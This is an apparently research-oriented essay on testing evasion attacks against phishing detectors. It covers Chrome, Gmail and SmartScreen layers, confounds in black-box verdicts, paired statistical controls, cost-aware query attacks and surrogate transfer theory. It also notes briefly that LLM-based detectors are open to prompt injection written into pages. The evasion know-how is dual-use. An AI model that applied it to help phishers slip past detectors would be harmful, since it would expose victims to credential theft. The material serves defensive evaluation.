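# Evaluating evasion attacks on black-box phishing detectors: transfer from surrogate models and the ethics of live testing

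## What a phishing detector is and what outsiders can see of it

Phishing is fraud in which someone poses as a trusted organisation to get people to hand over passwords, card numbers or money. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) divides an attack into three stages. The phisher first puts up a copy of a trusted website, often with a ready-made kit that takes little technical skill to use. The phisher then sends messages to persuade people to click on a link to the copy, and finally collects whatever the victims typed in and turns it into money.

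A phishing detector is a system that decides whether a web page, address or message is phishing. Deployed detectors protect people who use browsers, mail services and security products. Academics publish research detectors, usually with code, and anyone can run them in a laboratory. Companies keep most of the workings of deployed detectors private, which is reasonable because phishers would study them too. As a result, outsiders who want to know how easily a phisher could evade a deployed detector have very little information, often only whether a warning appears.

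### One page on its way to a victim

Suppose someone put a copy of a bank's login page online at a new address this morning and is emailing people the link.

The mail filter comes first. Google advertises that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing attempts and malware. It is hard to derive a miss rate for phishing from that figure because it combines phishing with ordinary spam, and a filter could reach 99.9% overall while doing considerably worse on carefully made phishing. Google describes the filter only in outline. Its *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, describes a new large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam, and credits it with blocking 20% more spam than before. According to an older ITPro report, *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*, Gmail also delays fewer than 0.05% of messages on average for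 closer analysis, so late delivery can be a faint clue that the filter flagged something suspicious.

When someone clicks a link in a message, the browser checks the address against a blocklist, a list of addresses that its maker has judged harmful. In 2020 Chrome used a copy of the list stored on the user's device and refreshed it about every 30 minutes. Google (2020) acknowledged that some phishing sites escaped detection between refreshes by switching domains quickly. According to Google's *Choose your Safe Browsing protection level in Chrome*, Chrome's default setting, Standard protection, now sends a disguised portion of the address through privacy servers that another company runs, so that neither company sees both the address visited and the user's IP address. Google then compares that portion with the lists of Safe Browsing, its service for finding harmful sites. Firefox, Safari and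 Opera also use the Safe Browsing list, while Microsoft's Edge uses a separate service, Defender SmartScreen.

Blocklists rarely flag an innocent page, but they often add phishing pages too late. Pourmohamad and colleagues cite earlier research in which 75% of victims reached phishing pages before the pages were blocklisted. In *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) put the average life of a malicious site at under ten minutes.

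A model inside the browser may detect a fake bank page that is only a few hours old and not yet on any blocklist. Pourmohamad and colleagues reconstructed how Chrome does this from its published source code, in versions from 2019 to 2023. The browser periodically downloads two models, one for a page's content and one for its appearance, along with a threshold for each. When a user visits a page, the browser extracts the page's features, computes a score from each model, and shows a warning if either score passes its threshold. At the same time, it reports the address and the features to Google.

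Edge also runs a model with a narrower purpose on the user's device. Microsoft's *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025) describes a computer vision model that looks for full-screen scams such as fake virus alerts. Edge turns it on by default on machines with more than 2 GB of memory and four processor cores. It is not meant to detect the bank page, which opens in an ordinary tab.

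The last layer runs on the maker's servers. Safe Browsing crawls the web for harmful sites and follows up reports from browsers. The servers classify the page a second time, a step Pourmohamad and colleagues could not observe. If this second check confirms that the page is phishing, its address goes on the blocklist and then to everyone else's browser. A phisher can interfere with this check by cloaking, which means showing the crawler a harmless page and the victim the phishing page.

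The longer the loop takes, the more people a scam can reach before it is blocked. Microsoft describes one scam, posing as a law-enforcement notice, that had reached 30% of its targets before the first user reported it. When the same scam later appeared at a new site, SmartScreen began blocking it after 5% had seen it. This is Microsoft's account of a single scam, so it illustrates the delay more than it measures it. Since Edge 142, a sensor can also alert SmartScreen as soon as the local model flags a page as suspicious, without waiting for a user report. Microsoft says the alert includes no screenshots.

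### Chrome's language model moves to the server

Chrome has had a language model in this chain since May 2025. In the first design, some behaviours typical of tech support scams triggered Gemini Nano, a small model on the user's device. It extracted signals such as the page's apparent intent, and Safe Browsing combined these with other information to reach a verdict. According to Bawa and colleagues, the model runs on the device because the browser loads short-lived sites before any crawler does and receives the page the victim sees, even if the site uses cloaking to show crawlers a different one.

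Google replaced that design on October 20, 2026. *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a Gemini model on Google's servers now does the analysis for users of Enhanced Protection, an opt-in mode. The model assesses which brand a page represents, what the page is for and how likely it is to be a scam. Safe Browsing then weighs the result together with the domain's reputation and other signals. Chrome sends page text only when a site already shows strong signs of a scam. The check now covers fake antivirus and fake browser-update pages as well as tech support scams. Plain credential phishing, like the bank page, is not on that list, so we can't assume that Gemini examines every suspicious login form.

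More than a billion people had Enhanced Protection on in 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*. Google says they are ten times safer from scams than people on the default setting. According to Pogorelec, Google based this figure on the average number of warnings that users of each mode saw. More warnings may well mean more protection, but they could also reflect more false alarms or different browsing habits among people who opt in.

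### How detectors tell a phishing page from a real one

The detectors that need the least computation use features of the address and of the HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page. A designer chooses measurable properties, such as the words in the address or the presence of a password form, and trains a model to weigh them. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh note in *PhishLang* that security vendors still favour such models for their own pipelines because the vendors have to process millions of addresses a day. But the features go stale when phishers change their habits or work out which features count, and the vendor then needs new features and fresh training data. Some related detectors compare the structure of a page's code with that of known phishing pages. They do badly when a new phishing kit resembles nothing in the collection, and modest rearrangements of the code can cause errors.

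Other detectors identify the brand a page is imitating. Phishpedia and PhishIntention, two research detectors often discussed in the literature, use one neural network to find the logo in a screenshot and a second to compare it with a reference list. If the logo matches a bank's but the address does not belong to that bank, the page is probably phishing. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, started from a list of 277 brands and 3,064 logo images when they tested detectors of this kind. VisualPhishNet compares whole screenshots instead. The approach identifies the imitated brand, so a human can check the reasoning. Its obvious gaps are brands missing from the list, logos that have changed since someone compiled it, and pages with no logo. DynaPhish is designed to fill the first gap by looking brands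 up through Google's search engine. Image processing also takes a lot of computation, and Saha Roy and Nilizadeh say that vendors rarely deploy screenshot-based detectors at scale, although Chrome's visual model shows that some version of the approach can run on an ordinary device.

The newest detectors use language models. Most adapt a pretrained model, which has already been trained on broad data and is often public, to phishing. PhishLang starts from MobileBERT, a small model with about 25 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). A parser first reduces the page's code to the parts that address or act on the visitor (headings, links, forms, buttons and scripts), and the model then classifies the result. The dataset contained the code of 22,419 phishing pages and 26,000 legitimate ones, with 30% held back for testing. MobileBERT reached 96% accuracy, with a median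 of 0.39 seconds per page and 74 MB of memory. Llama 2, a much larger model, reached 97% but took 34 seconds and nearly 5 GB. All the models in that comparison date from 2023 or earlier, so the time and memory figures are out of date, but developers still have to choose between a small model that can run on the user's device and a large one that usually needs a server.

A developer can also skip the training, give the page to a general-purpose commercial model and ask whether it is phishing. That exposes the detector to prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text on the page to look like instructions to the model.

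### Misses, false alarms and the threshold between them

A detector's errors are either false negatives, which are phishing pages it lets through, or false positives, which are legitimate pages it flags. Both rates matter when judging a detector, because one that flags nearly everything will catch a lot of phishing. When Ji and colleagues tested PhishZoo, an early logo-matching detector, they found a detection accuracy of 78.25% but a false positive rate of 93.2%.

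False positives are a serious problem for a browser maker because few of the pages people visit are phishing pages. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 of every million page visits lead to phishing, and that a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the rest. It would issue about 1,090 warnings, and roughly 1,000 of them would be wrong. People would soon learn to click past the warnings. A maker therefore has good reason to set the detection threshold high and accept more misses, which makes evasion somewhat easier.

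Since Chrome's October 2026 update, Enhanced Protection users can get one of two warnings. Sites that Google classes as dangerous still get the full-page red screen. "Suspicious" sites, which Google defines as a "lower confidence verdict, possible risk of user harm", get a milder pop-up. *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that users who see the pop-up can either go back or mark the site as safe. Google says the milder format lets it show more warnings. It also complicates testing, because testers have to decide whether a phishing page that gets only the pop-up has evaded the detector.

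### What counts as evasion

An evasion attack is a change to a phishing page or message that makes a detector miss it while it still deceives people. A detector gives page *x* a score *s*(*x*) and flags the page when *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *t* is its threshold. The attacker starts with a seed page *x* that the detector flags and looks for an altered version *x′* with *s*(*x′*) < *t*. The altered page must still deceive people, because a blank page would also score below *t* without being able to steal anything.

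So the altered page has to load in an ordinary browser, convince a person, and still work, which for the bank page means that the form sends the password to the phisher. Researchers distinguish between feature space, the list of numbers that a detector computes from a page, and problem space, the page itself. Someone working only in feature space can lower a score by choosing a combination of numbers that no working page would produce. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh avoided this by testing PhishLang against 16 kinds of change to the page itself, all of which left the layout unchanged.

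It is harder to establish whether people still fall for the page, and software cannot determine this. Among real phishing pages, Ji and colleagues found a copy of Facebook's login form with the name in capitals and a different typeface, a change many visitors would probably not notice. Removing the logo altogether also defeats a logo-based detector, but the page may then fool fewer people, and a page without a login form needs another way to get the password. A study that counts only the detector's misses will overstate the danger to the extent that its altered pages no longer convince people.

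### How much an outsider can see

Researchers classify tests by how much the tester knows about the detector. In a white-box test, the tester knows its model, features and weights (the numbers set in training). In a black-box test, the tester can choose inputs and see outputs but knows nothing of the detector's workings. A grey-box test is anything in between, such as one where the tester knows which features the detector uses but not how it weighs them. Each input the tester sends to see the output is called a query. If the detector returns a score, the tester can tell whether a change brought the page closer to the threshold, but a yes-or-no verdict shows only which side of it the page is on.

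A tester who cannot see inside the target may build the attack on a surrogate, a model that is open to inspection. If the attack then works on the target, it has transferred. The transfer rate is the share of pages that the target misses after the attack, among those it caught in their original form. Pages the target originally missed are excluded because missing them again would not show that the attack worked.

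Deployed protection does not fit neatly into any one box, since its layers differ so much in what they reveal.

| Layer | Code or model | Score | Verdict | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's filter | Hidden | Hidden | Inbox, spam folder or no delivery | Late arrival of a few messages |
| Blocklists (Safe Browsing, SmartScreen) | Grounds for listing hidden | None | Yes or no for each address | Time until an address appears |
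| Chrome's in-browser models, 2019–2023 | Open to anyone who extracts them | Visible in logs | Warning or none | Little |
| Edge's Scareware blocker | On the device, but public only in outline | Not shown | Warning or none | Little |
| Chrome's Gemini check, since October 2026 | Hidden | Hidden | Warning or none, after Safe Browsing adds other signals | Not published |
| Makers' crawlers and server-side classifiers | Hidden | Hidden | Nothing direct, only a later blocklist entry | Time from report to entry |

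Chrome's detector, listed in this table, became closer to a black box when it switched to a server-side Gemini model. Under the earlier design, an outsider with the on-device model would still have lacked Safe Browsing, which gave the final verdict. Now outsiders can't access the model either. Rijo notes that Google has published neither the threshold between "suspicious" and "dangerous" nor the deceptive patterns that trigger the milder warning.

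Even a yes-or-no verdict may depend on the user. With the 2020 blocklist, Google could not tell which address a user had visited, so every user got the same answer. Google presented Enhanced Protection as overcoming that limit, because it could tailor protection to the threats a particular user faced. A tester with a newly installed browser and no history may therefore get a different verdict than a phisher's target would.

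## Why a verdict from a black-box detector is hard to interpret

Suppose a tester alters the copy of the bank's login page, puts the new version online, opens it in Chrome and sees no warning. The alteration may have fooled the detector, but there would also be no warning if no detector had examined the page, or if Chrome would have let the original through as well. A warning isn't conclusive either, since Chrome may have flagged the address without examining the page.

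### Pages that the model never examined

A detector on a company's servers can only classify a page that its crawler has fetched. In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) put 2,862 harmless imitations of PayPal's login page online in six rounds, reported them to blocklist makers and other anti-phishing organisations, and logged the visits. The researchers monitored 4,158 addresses, including links that redirected to the pages, and crawlers never visited 90 of them. In one round, Google's crawler did not visit a page that SmartScreen had blocked and many other crawlers had visited. Someone counting only warnings would have recorded a miss by Google's classifier, even though it had never received the page.

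A detector's verdict can depend more on how a tester reports a page than on the page itself. Oest and colleagues set up two groups of 54 pages that showed a fake login form only to visitors in the United States. They reported one group through Google's ordinary web form and the other through a Chrome extension that attaches evidence, such as a screenshot and the page's source code. Safe Browsing blocked 20.4% of the first group and 90.7% of the second. A tester who had used only the form would have concluded that this kind of cloaking usually evades Google's detection. Crawlers retrieved half of the pages in the first group, so failure to fetch pages explains only part of that group's low block rate. The team ran the comparison once, but a 70-point gap between groups of that size is not chance.

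Some phishing reports may not arrive. In *First try at site submission always fails*, Mäkelä (2026) complained that Google's phishing report form always rejected the first attempt. Google's account replied that it had passed the problem on for assessment.

Phishers also use cloaking to keep crawlers from seeing their pages. *PhishParrot* (2025) cites an analysis that found cloaking in 2,831 of 2,933 phishing kits, and cloaking delayed blocking in both *PhishTime* and the earlier *PhishFarm* tests by Oest, Safaei and colleagues. Cloaking is an evasion attack, but when it succeeds, we don't learn whether the model would have recognised the page if the crawler had received it.

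A model inside the browser doesn't need a crawler, but it can fail to run. When Pourmohamad and colleagues opened 300 known phishing pages in May 2020, 34% never reached Chrome's classifier, so even a perfect model would have missed them. They traced 37% of these failures to a model that had not loaded and 22% to trouble capturing or reloading the page. Smaller shares occurred because Chrome could not extract the features or load the scoring code, and the logs showed no clear reason for the rest.

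### Pages caught for the wrong reason

An outsider who sees a warning may not know whether the blocklist or the browser's own model produced it. If a tester puts a second altered page on a domain where a detector has already caught the first, the domain's record may be enough to trigger a warning. When Oest and colleagues reused domains, blocklists blocked only 4.3% of the new pages as soon as they went up, so this seems to be uncommon. For their other experiments, they gave each page a fresh domain. They built the names from random English words and registered them six months ahead so that the domains would not look new.

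A more direct check is to put a harmless page at the same kind of address. In *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts on an address from many security vendors, 68 at the time. Their imitation phishing pages had random 50-character domain names, which might themselves look suspicious. They put an ordinary personal blog on another such domain, and VirusTotal labelled it benign throughout the next month. One blog is weak evidence, but a larger test could easily include a harmless page for every phishing page.

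A detector can also block a phishing page for a reason unrelated to phishing. SmartScreen blocked 42.6% of one group of PhishTime pages that sat behind a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, while the other blocklists caught none. SmartScreen had classified the puzzle's scrambled code as malware, so its higher rate was not evidence that it could get past the puzzle.

### Detectors that change during the test

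Chrome's content model had a fixed threshold of 0.5 until September 2020. Google then began sending the threshold along with the model, and Pourmohamad and colleagues found values of about 0.9, then 0.2, then 0.5 again. The models also changed, so scores from successive versions are not comparable.

A fault outside the detector can disrupt results more than a new model does. In PhishTime's rounds of May and July 2019, Safe Browsing and SmartScreen caught every page that used no evasion. In September, Safe Browsing caught 64.8% of such pages and SmartScreen 61.1%, although the pages looked the same as before. Oest and colleagues traced much of the drop to PayPal's anti-phishing crawler, which had stopped visiting most of the pages they reported to PayPal. In October, both blocklists again caught at least 98%. Someone who had tested original pages in July and altered ones in September would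 have attributed a drop of more than a third to the alteration.

Verdicts on a single address can also change over time. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports on Phishing* (2022) describes an address that the vendor Sophos labelled "malware" and "phishing" on alternating days before settling on "phishing".

Even the tester's own browser can behave differently from one visit to the next. According to Google (2024), Chrome checks its local caches before querying the Safe Browsing server about an address, and if several requests to the server fail, it temporarily relies on the older list stored on the device. Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private* adds that Chrome sometimes uses the stored list in Incognito mode and turns off some security features there. A tester who opens an Incognito window to get a clean start may therefore be testing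 weaker protection than most people have.

Testing a page can also change later verdicts on it, because Chrome reports suspicious pages to Google. Under Enhanced Protection, it sends the addresses people visit and small samples of page content as well. In April 2023, Pourmohamad and colleagues used Chrome's default protection to visit 35 fake login pages that they had not reported to anyone. Within seven days, 18 were on Google's blocklist. With Enhanced Protection, 23 of another 35 were. Anyone who retested a blocklisted address would have got a warning, whatever score the model gave the page.

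Reporting has a larger effect. After Saha Roy and Nilizadeh reported the phishing pages that PhishLang found, Safe Browsing's detection of one class of evasive page rose from 35% to 73%, and SmartScreen's detection of another class rose from 18% to 86%. The same pages were tested before and after the report, so the detectors may have added their addresses to a blocklist rather than learned to recognise the attack. Either way, a second test on those addresses would be worthless.

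Oest and colleagues avoided this by turning off the browsers' own phishing detection and showing their monitoring machines a harmless page. Their results therefore leave out the model inside the browser.

### Verdicts that are hard to collect

A tester needs the detector's output to confirm an evasion. *Towards Adversarial Phishing Detection* (Panum, Hageman and colleagues, 2020) assessed a group of influential and recent research detectors and found that none had a public implementation, so even their output was difficult to obtain. Many deployed products show a verdict only on a user's screen. Oest and colleagues ran 40 virtual machines to check each page in six desktop browsers at least every ten minutes. They had one Android phone for mobile browsers and could not measure how quickly Opera blocked pages on it.

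VirusTotal is a convenient substitute for querying a vendor's product directly, but its label can differ from the product's verdict. Peng and colleagues could compare the two only for the 18 of 68 vendors that had their own public scanning interface, and the results differed for eight of them. Google's own interface flagged PayPal pages that VirusTotal listed as benign under Google's name, perhaps because VirusTotal runs reduced versions of some scanners. VirusTotal also collected a vendor's finished result only when someone submitted the address a second time, so a tester who scanned once got an out-of-date answer.

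The remaining option is to visit pages by hand or with ordinary browsers, which doesn't guarantee a clear result either. In a 2022 test described in *Slipping through the net*, the British consumer organisation Which? entered the addresses of 800 newly discovered phishing sites into several browsers. On Windows, Firefox blocked 85% and Chrome 28%. Google replied that Firefox relies mainly on Safe Browsing, so a large difference was very unlikely. PhishTime gives this argument some support, since the desktop versions of Firefox and Chrome blocked the same share of its pages, with Firefox about ten minutes slower on average. But the argument doesn't explain the gap Which? found. The test's published results omit browser versions, protection settings and the time of each visit, any of which might account for it.

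### Comparing each altered page with its original

Testing every altered page alongside its unaltered seed page partly solves most of these problems. The two pages need the same kind of fresh address and the same host, and the tester has to report and visit them in the same way at about the same time. A crawler failure during the test would then affect both pages.

The useful measure is the conditional success rate, which extends the transfer rate to any attack, whether or not the tester built it on a surrogate:

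conditional success rate = (pairs with the seed caught and the altered page missed) ÷ (pairs with the seed caught)

The raw miss rate is the share of all altered pages that the detector missed. In this invented test of 200 pairs, the two differ widely.

| | Altered page missed | Altered page caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed caught | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Seed missed | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

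The raw miss rate of 65% (130 of 200) overstates the attack's success, because the detector also missed 60% of the seeds. Of the 80 pages it caught in their original form, 16 evaded it after alteration, a conditional success rate of 20%.

With only 80 pairs in the denominator, that 20% is imprecise. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

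where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of pairs and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Putting in *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 80 gives 12.7% to 30.0%. The same formula gives 58.2% to 71.3% for the raw miss rate, so a larger sample would not bring the two figures together. They measure different things.

The table also has 6 pairs in which the detector missed the seed and caught the altered page. McNemar's test, designed for paired yes-or-no results, sets aside the 178 pairs in which both pages got the same verdict. If the alteration made no difference, the other 22 would still split at least as unevenly as 16 to 6 by chance about 5% of the time, so it is not clear that this attack works.

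That caution is justified because real detectors often give identical pages different verdicts. Peng and colleagues put up 18 PayPal pages with the same content, and the best vendors flagged 14. The pages had different random domain names, and the team had submitted each one directly to a different vendor, but neither difference obviously explains the misses. Suppose a detector catches any such copy with a probability of 14 in 18, independently of the others. If a tester paired each copy with another copy and called the second one "altered", the conditional success rate would be about 22% with no attack, which is higher than the 20% in the invented example. A tester can account for this by adding a second untouched copy to every pair and measuring how often the detector misses it after catching the first.

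The interval is also valid only if the pairs are independent. Eighty pages made from four phishing kits are closer to four tests than to eighty, so the real uncertainty is much greater than the calculated interval. The imitated brand can also affect the verdict. On the first VirusTotal scan, more than ten vendors flagged Peng and colleagues' PayPal pages, but none flagged their imitations of the US tax agency's site. All of PhishTime's pages imitated PayPal, which Oest and colleagues acknowledge may have skewed their results.

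### How the layers combine

A well-measured success rate against one layer still doesn't show how many phishing pages reach people. Suppose a mail filter misses 90% of some set of attacks, a blocklist misses 50% and the browser's model misses 30%. If the three err independently, the share that gets past all of them is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.135

Out of 1,000 attacks, 900 get past the filter, 450 of those get past the blocklist, and 135 reach the victim without a warning. A report on the filter alone would put the attack success rate at 90% instead of 13.5%, almost seven times too high.

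Multiplying the rates is only right if the attacks that get past the first layers are no harder than average for the next. Strictly, the last factor should be the browser model's miss rate among attacks that the other two missed. If that were 60% instead of 30%, the result would double to 27%. With only the three separate rates, we can say only that between 0% and 30% of the attacks get through.

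Detectors are likely to share failures for several reasons. Cloaking can hide a page from every company's crawler at once. Chrome's in-browser detections feed Google's blocklist, so a page that the browser misses is also less likely to be listed. When PayPal's crawler failed in September 2019, coverage fell in all three blocklists that Oest and colleagues monitored. Peng and colleagues found that three vendors, Netcraft, Emsisoft and Fortinet, flagged exactly the same 26 of 36 pages. If two vendors had picked pages at random, each flagging the same number per brand as these vendors did, their picks would have matched about once in 57 million tries. Peng and colleagues suspect that some vendors copy each other's lists but did not confirm it, and a shared blind spot could have the same effect.

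Dependence between detectors can occasionally help the defender. The scrambled CAPTCHA code that kept crawlers out also set off SmartScreen's malware detection. The combined miss rate can't be guessed reliably, so it has to be measured by sending the same pages through the whole chain.

### What a report of such a test must state

PhishTime is a good model, since Oest and colleagues published their controls and limitations along with the results. At a minimum, readers need to know:

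- The date of each report and visit, so that they can spot a temporary fault like the one in September 2019.
- The product's version and protection level. Google's *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* put Enhanced Protection at twice as safe as Standard in 2025, and Google's later figure was ten times.
- The region from which the tester visited, because some phishing pages appear only to visitors from certain countries.
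- The source of the seed pages, the brands they imitate and how many come from the same kit.
- The results for the controls, including untouched seeds and harmless pages, and the number of pages that no crawler fetched.
- The time to a verdict, with the median and the point at which the tester stopped watching. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), PhishTank listed domains an average of 167.7 days after another blocklist had caught them, but the median was 4.4 days.
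- The false positive rate, measured on legitimate pages that a detector might plausibly confuse with phishing. *PhishLumos* (2025) reports no false positives among top-ranking websites, which is an easier test than the login page of a small credit union.

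## What theory says about attacks without inside knowledge

The problems that make a black-box verdict hard for a tester to interpret also hinder phishers. A phisher who can't see inside a detector can send it altered pages and learn from the responses, or build the attack on a surrogate and hope it transfers. Queries provide information about the actual target but can also expose the attacker. Experiments on a surrogate are private and unlimited, but the attack may not transfer if the surrogate differs too much from the target.

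Researchers worked out most of the theory on images, so how far it applies to phishing pages is a separate question.

### Learning from scores and from verdicts

If a detector returns a score, an attacker can try small changes and keep the ones that lower it. With enough trials, the attacker can estimate the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest.

When an attacker sees only a yes-or-no verdict, most small changes to an input have no visible effect. Verdict-only attacks therefore work near the decision boundary, where the score equals the threshold and a small change can flip the verdict. They start from an input that the detector lets through, move it towards the original phishing input until the detector flags it, and then look for directions in which the boundary lies closer to the original.

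An attacker who sees only a classifier's decisions, and not its scores, needs many queries. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the first such attack, from 2017, needed more than 100,000 queries to reliably find small alterations to images that would fool the classifier. Later attacks cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that security systems would return scores, and most layers of deployed phishing protection show users only a warning or nothing.

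### What a flagged query costs

Researchers used to compare these attacks by the total number of queries. That makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee for each one. But a phisher whose page is flagged may lose the domain and the hosting account, while a page that gets through costs much less. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed counting the two separately:

cost = *Q*_total × *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged × *c*_flagged

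Here *c*₀ is the cost of any query and *c*_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. In tests of five well-known attacks against an image classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged.

Much of the waste comes from the way attacks locate the boundary. Suppose it lies along a line of 1,000 small steps between an input that passes and one that the detector flags. A binary search, which halves the interval each time, needs about ten queries, but roughly half of them will be flagged. Advancing one step at a time from the passing end takes about 500 queries on average, but only the last is flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when you have only one egg. With a second egg, meaning a second flagged query, the attacker can advance about 32 steps at a time until the first flag, then return to the last point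 that passed and advance one step at a time, which takes at most about 63 queries in total.

Searches like these reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The largest reduction was for Opt, an old and inefficient attack, whose flagged queries fell from 4,975 to 686. The improvement is much smaller when compared with HopSkipJump, a newer attack that already needed only 953. The modified Opt also made about 350 times as many unflagged queries as the original. The best trade-off was a modified version of the RayS attack, which needed less than half as many flagged queries as the original but two to three times as many queries overall.

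Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. To reach the same typical size of alteration, the original attack made 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the modified one made 311, with 79 flagged. The original makes fewer queries overall, but the modified attack has the lower total cost once the extra cost of a flagged query is about equal to the base cost of a query. If the extra cost is 100 times the base cost, the formula gives 17,425 for the original and 8,211 for the modified attack.

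The commercial service charged the same for every query and had no penalty for flagged ones, so Debenedetti and colleagues based the penalty on Facebook's 2023 rules, under which seven violations led to a first restriction. On that basis, the original attack would use up 25 accounts per image and the modified one 12.

Ignoring unflagged queries would also be a mistake. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) considers an attack that makes a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If a platform suspends an account after ten violations, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. If it also limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, and the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches the limit, the unflagged queries use up about 400. That ratio may be exaggerated, since the figures that Debenedetti and colleagues published for their modified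 HopSkipJump come to nearer 186,000 unflagged queries per 100 flagged. Even then, the unflagged queries would use up 77 accounts, compared with ten for the flagged ones.

*A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (ICLR 2026) adjusts the search to the relative cost of a flagged query. If a flagged query costs *c* times as much as an unflagged one, the search advances by about 1/(*c* + 1) of the remaining interval instead of half. When *c* is 1, this is an ordinary binary search, and when *c* is enormous, the search moves in tiny steps, as in the one-egg method. At *c* = 1,000, a binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as this search. The published version reports alterations up to 40% smaller than those of earlier attacks in some settings.

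Deployed phishing detectors are harder to search in this way. Each query, even one that isn't flagged, may require putting a page online at a new address and waiting. The search also depends on correct verdicts, because one wrong verdict can send a binary search into the wrong half of the interval. If a detector caught identical pages only as often as the best vendors in Peng and colleagues' experiment, 14 times in 18, a search with five queries that should be flagged would get all five verdicts right only about 28% of the time.

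Web pages also don't vary smoothly, since there is no useful halfway point between a page with a login form and one without. Debenedetti and colleagues met a mild version of this problem with the commercial image detector, which accepts only whole-number pixel values. They found it much harder to evade than their laboratory models and suspect that this was why. Query attacks on phishing pages are still possible, and one laboratory attack on detectors that read HTML uses only 30 queries. But a laboratory detector returns its result immediately, and querying it never gets the attacker's domain taken down.

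### Watching for related queries

An attacker's queries tend to be near-copies of each other, which is unusual among ordinary users' queries. A detector's maker can therefore also record recent queries and look for suspicious clusters, even if the detector flagged none of the individual queries. Debenedetti and colleagues cite two defences that monitor sequences of queries, but did not test their attacks against them. Their modified attacks might do badly against such defences, since they avoid flags by sending many more related queries.

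Attackers can respond by spreading queries over many accounts, which brings back the cost of accounts. Near-copies are common in phishing because many phishers use the same kits. A detector's maker may not be able to tell whether near-copies come from a methodical search or a popular kit, but it has good reason to block both.

This defence works only if the detector's maker receives the queries. Anyone who extracted Chrome's in-browser models could test pages on them offline, without Google knowing. Now that Chrome's Gemini check runs on Google's servers, Google could in principle look for related pages among those that Chrome sends. Google has published nothing that indicates whether it does.

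### Why an attack on one model can work on another

An attack built on a surrogate needs no queries to the target until the attacker launches it. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives a simple approximation for how well such an attack should work.

Let ℓ(*x*) be the target's loss on a phishing page *x*, a number that grows as the detector becomes more wrong about the page. If we take the loss to be minus the score, a rise of 1 in the loss is a fall of 1 in the score. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast the loss changes with each feature of the page, and its length, the norm ‖∇ℓ‖, is the rate of change in the steepest direction. For a small change δ,

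ℓ(*x* + δ) ≈ ℓ(*x*) + δ · ∇ℓ

The attacker would like to move along ∇ℓ but doesn't know it. They do know the surrogate's gradient, ∇ℓ̂. If they can make a change of total size ε, the best choice against the surrogate is to go in the direction of its gradient:

δ = ε ∇ℓ̂ ÷ ‖∇ℓ̂‖

Putting this change into the approximation for the target gives

change in the target's loss ≈ ε (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) ÷ ‖∇ℓ̂‖ = ε ‖∇ℓ‖ cos θ

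where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if the attack on the surrogate makes the page easier for the target to catch. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. With a white-box attack the cosine is 1, so ε‖∇ℓ‖ is the most that a change of this size can achieve, as long as the approximation holds.

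Suppose a page's score is 2 above the target's threshold (a margin of 2), the target's gradient has a norm of 4, and the attacker makes a change of size 1.

| Cosine | Fall in the target's score | Margin after the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 × 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.8 | Still caught |
| 0.6 | 1 × 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | −0.4 | Missed |
| 1 (white box) | 1 × 4 × 1 = 4 | −2 | Missed |

The attack works if the cosine is above 0.5. An attacker with the weaker surrogate could also succeed with a change of size 1.67 or more, although a larger change is more likely to make the page unconvincing.

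Across many pages, the transfer rate depends on how the margins are spread. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 4, with all else equal, a cosine of 0.3 would give a transfer rate of 30% and a cosine of 0.6 would give 60%. If most margins were below 1, most attacks would transfer even from the poor surrogate. When a detector's maker raises the threshold to avoid false alarms, every margin shrinks and more attacks transfer.

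The example also shows why a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust. With a cosine of 0.3, the transfer attack falls well short, yet a white-box attack of the same size lowers the score by twice as much as it needs to. A tester who sees only the failure can't tell whether the detector is robust, with a small gradient or large margins, or the surrogate was badly chosen.

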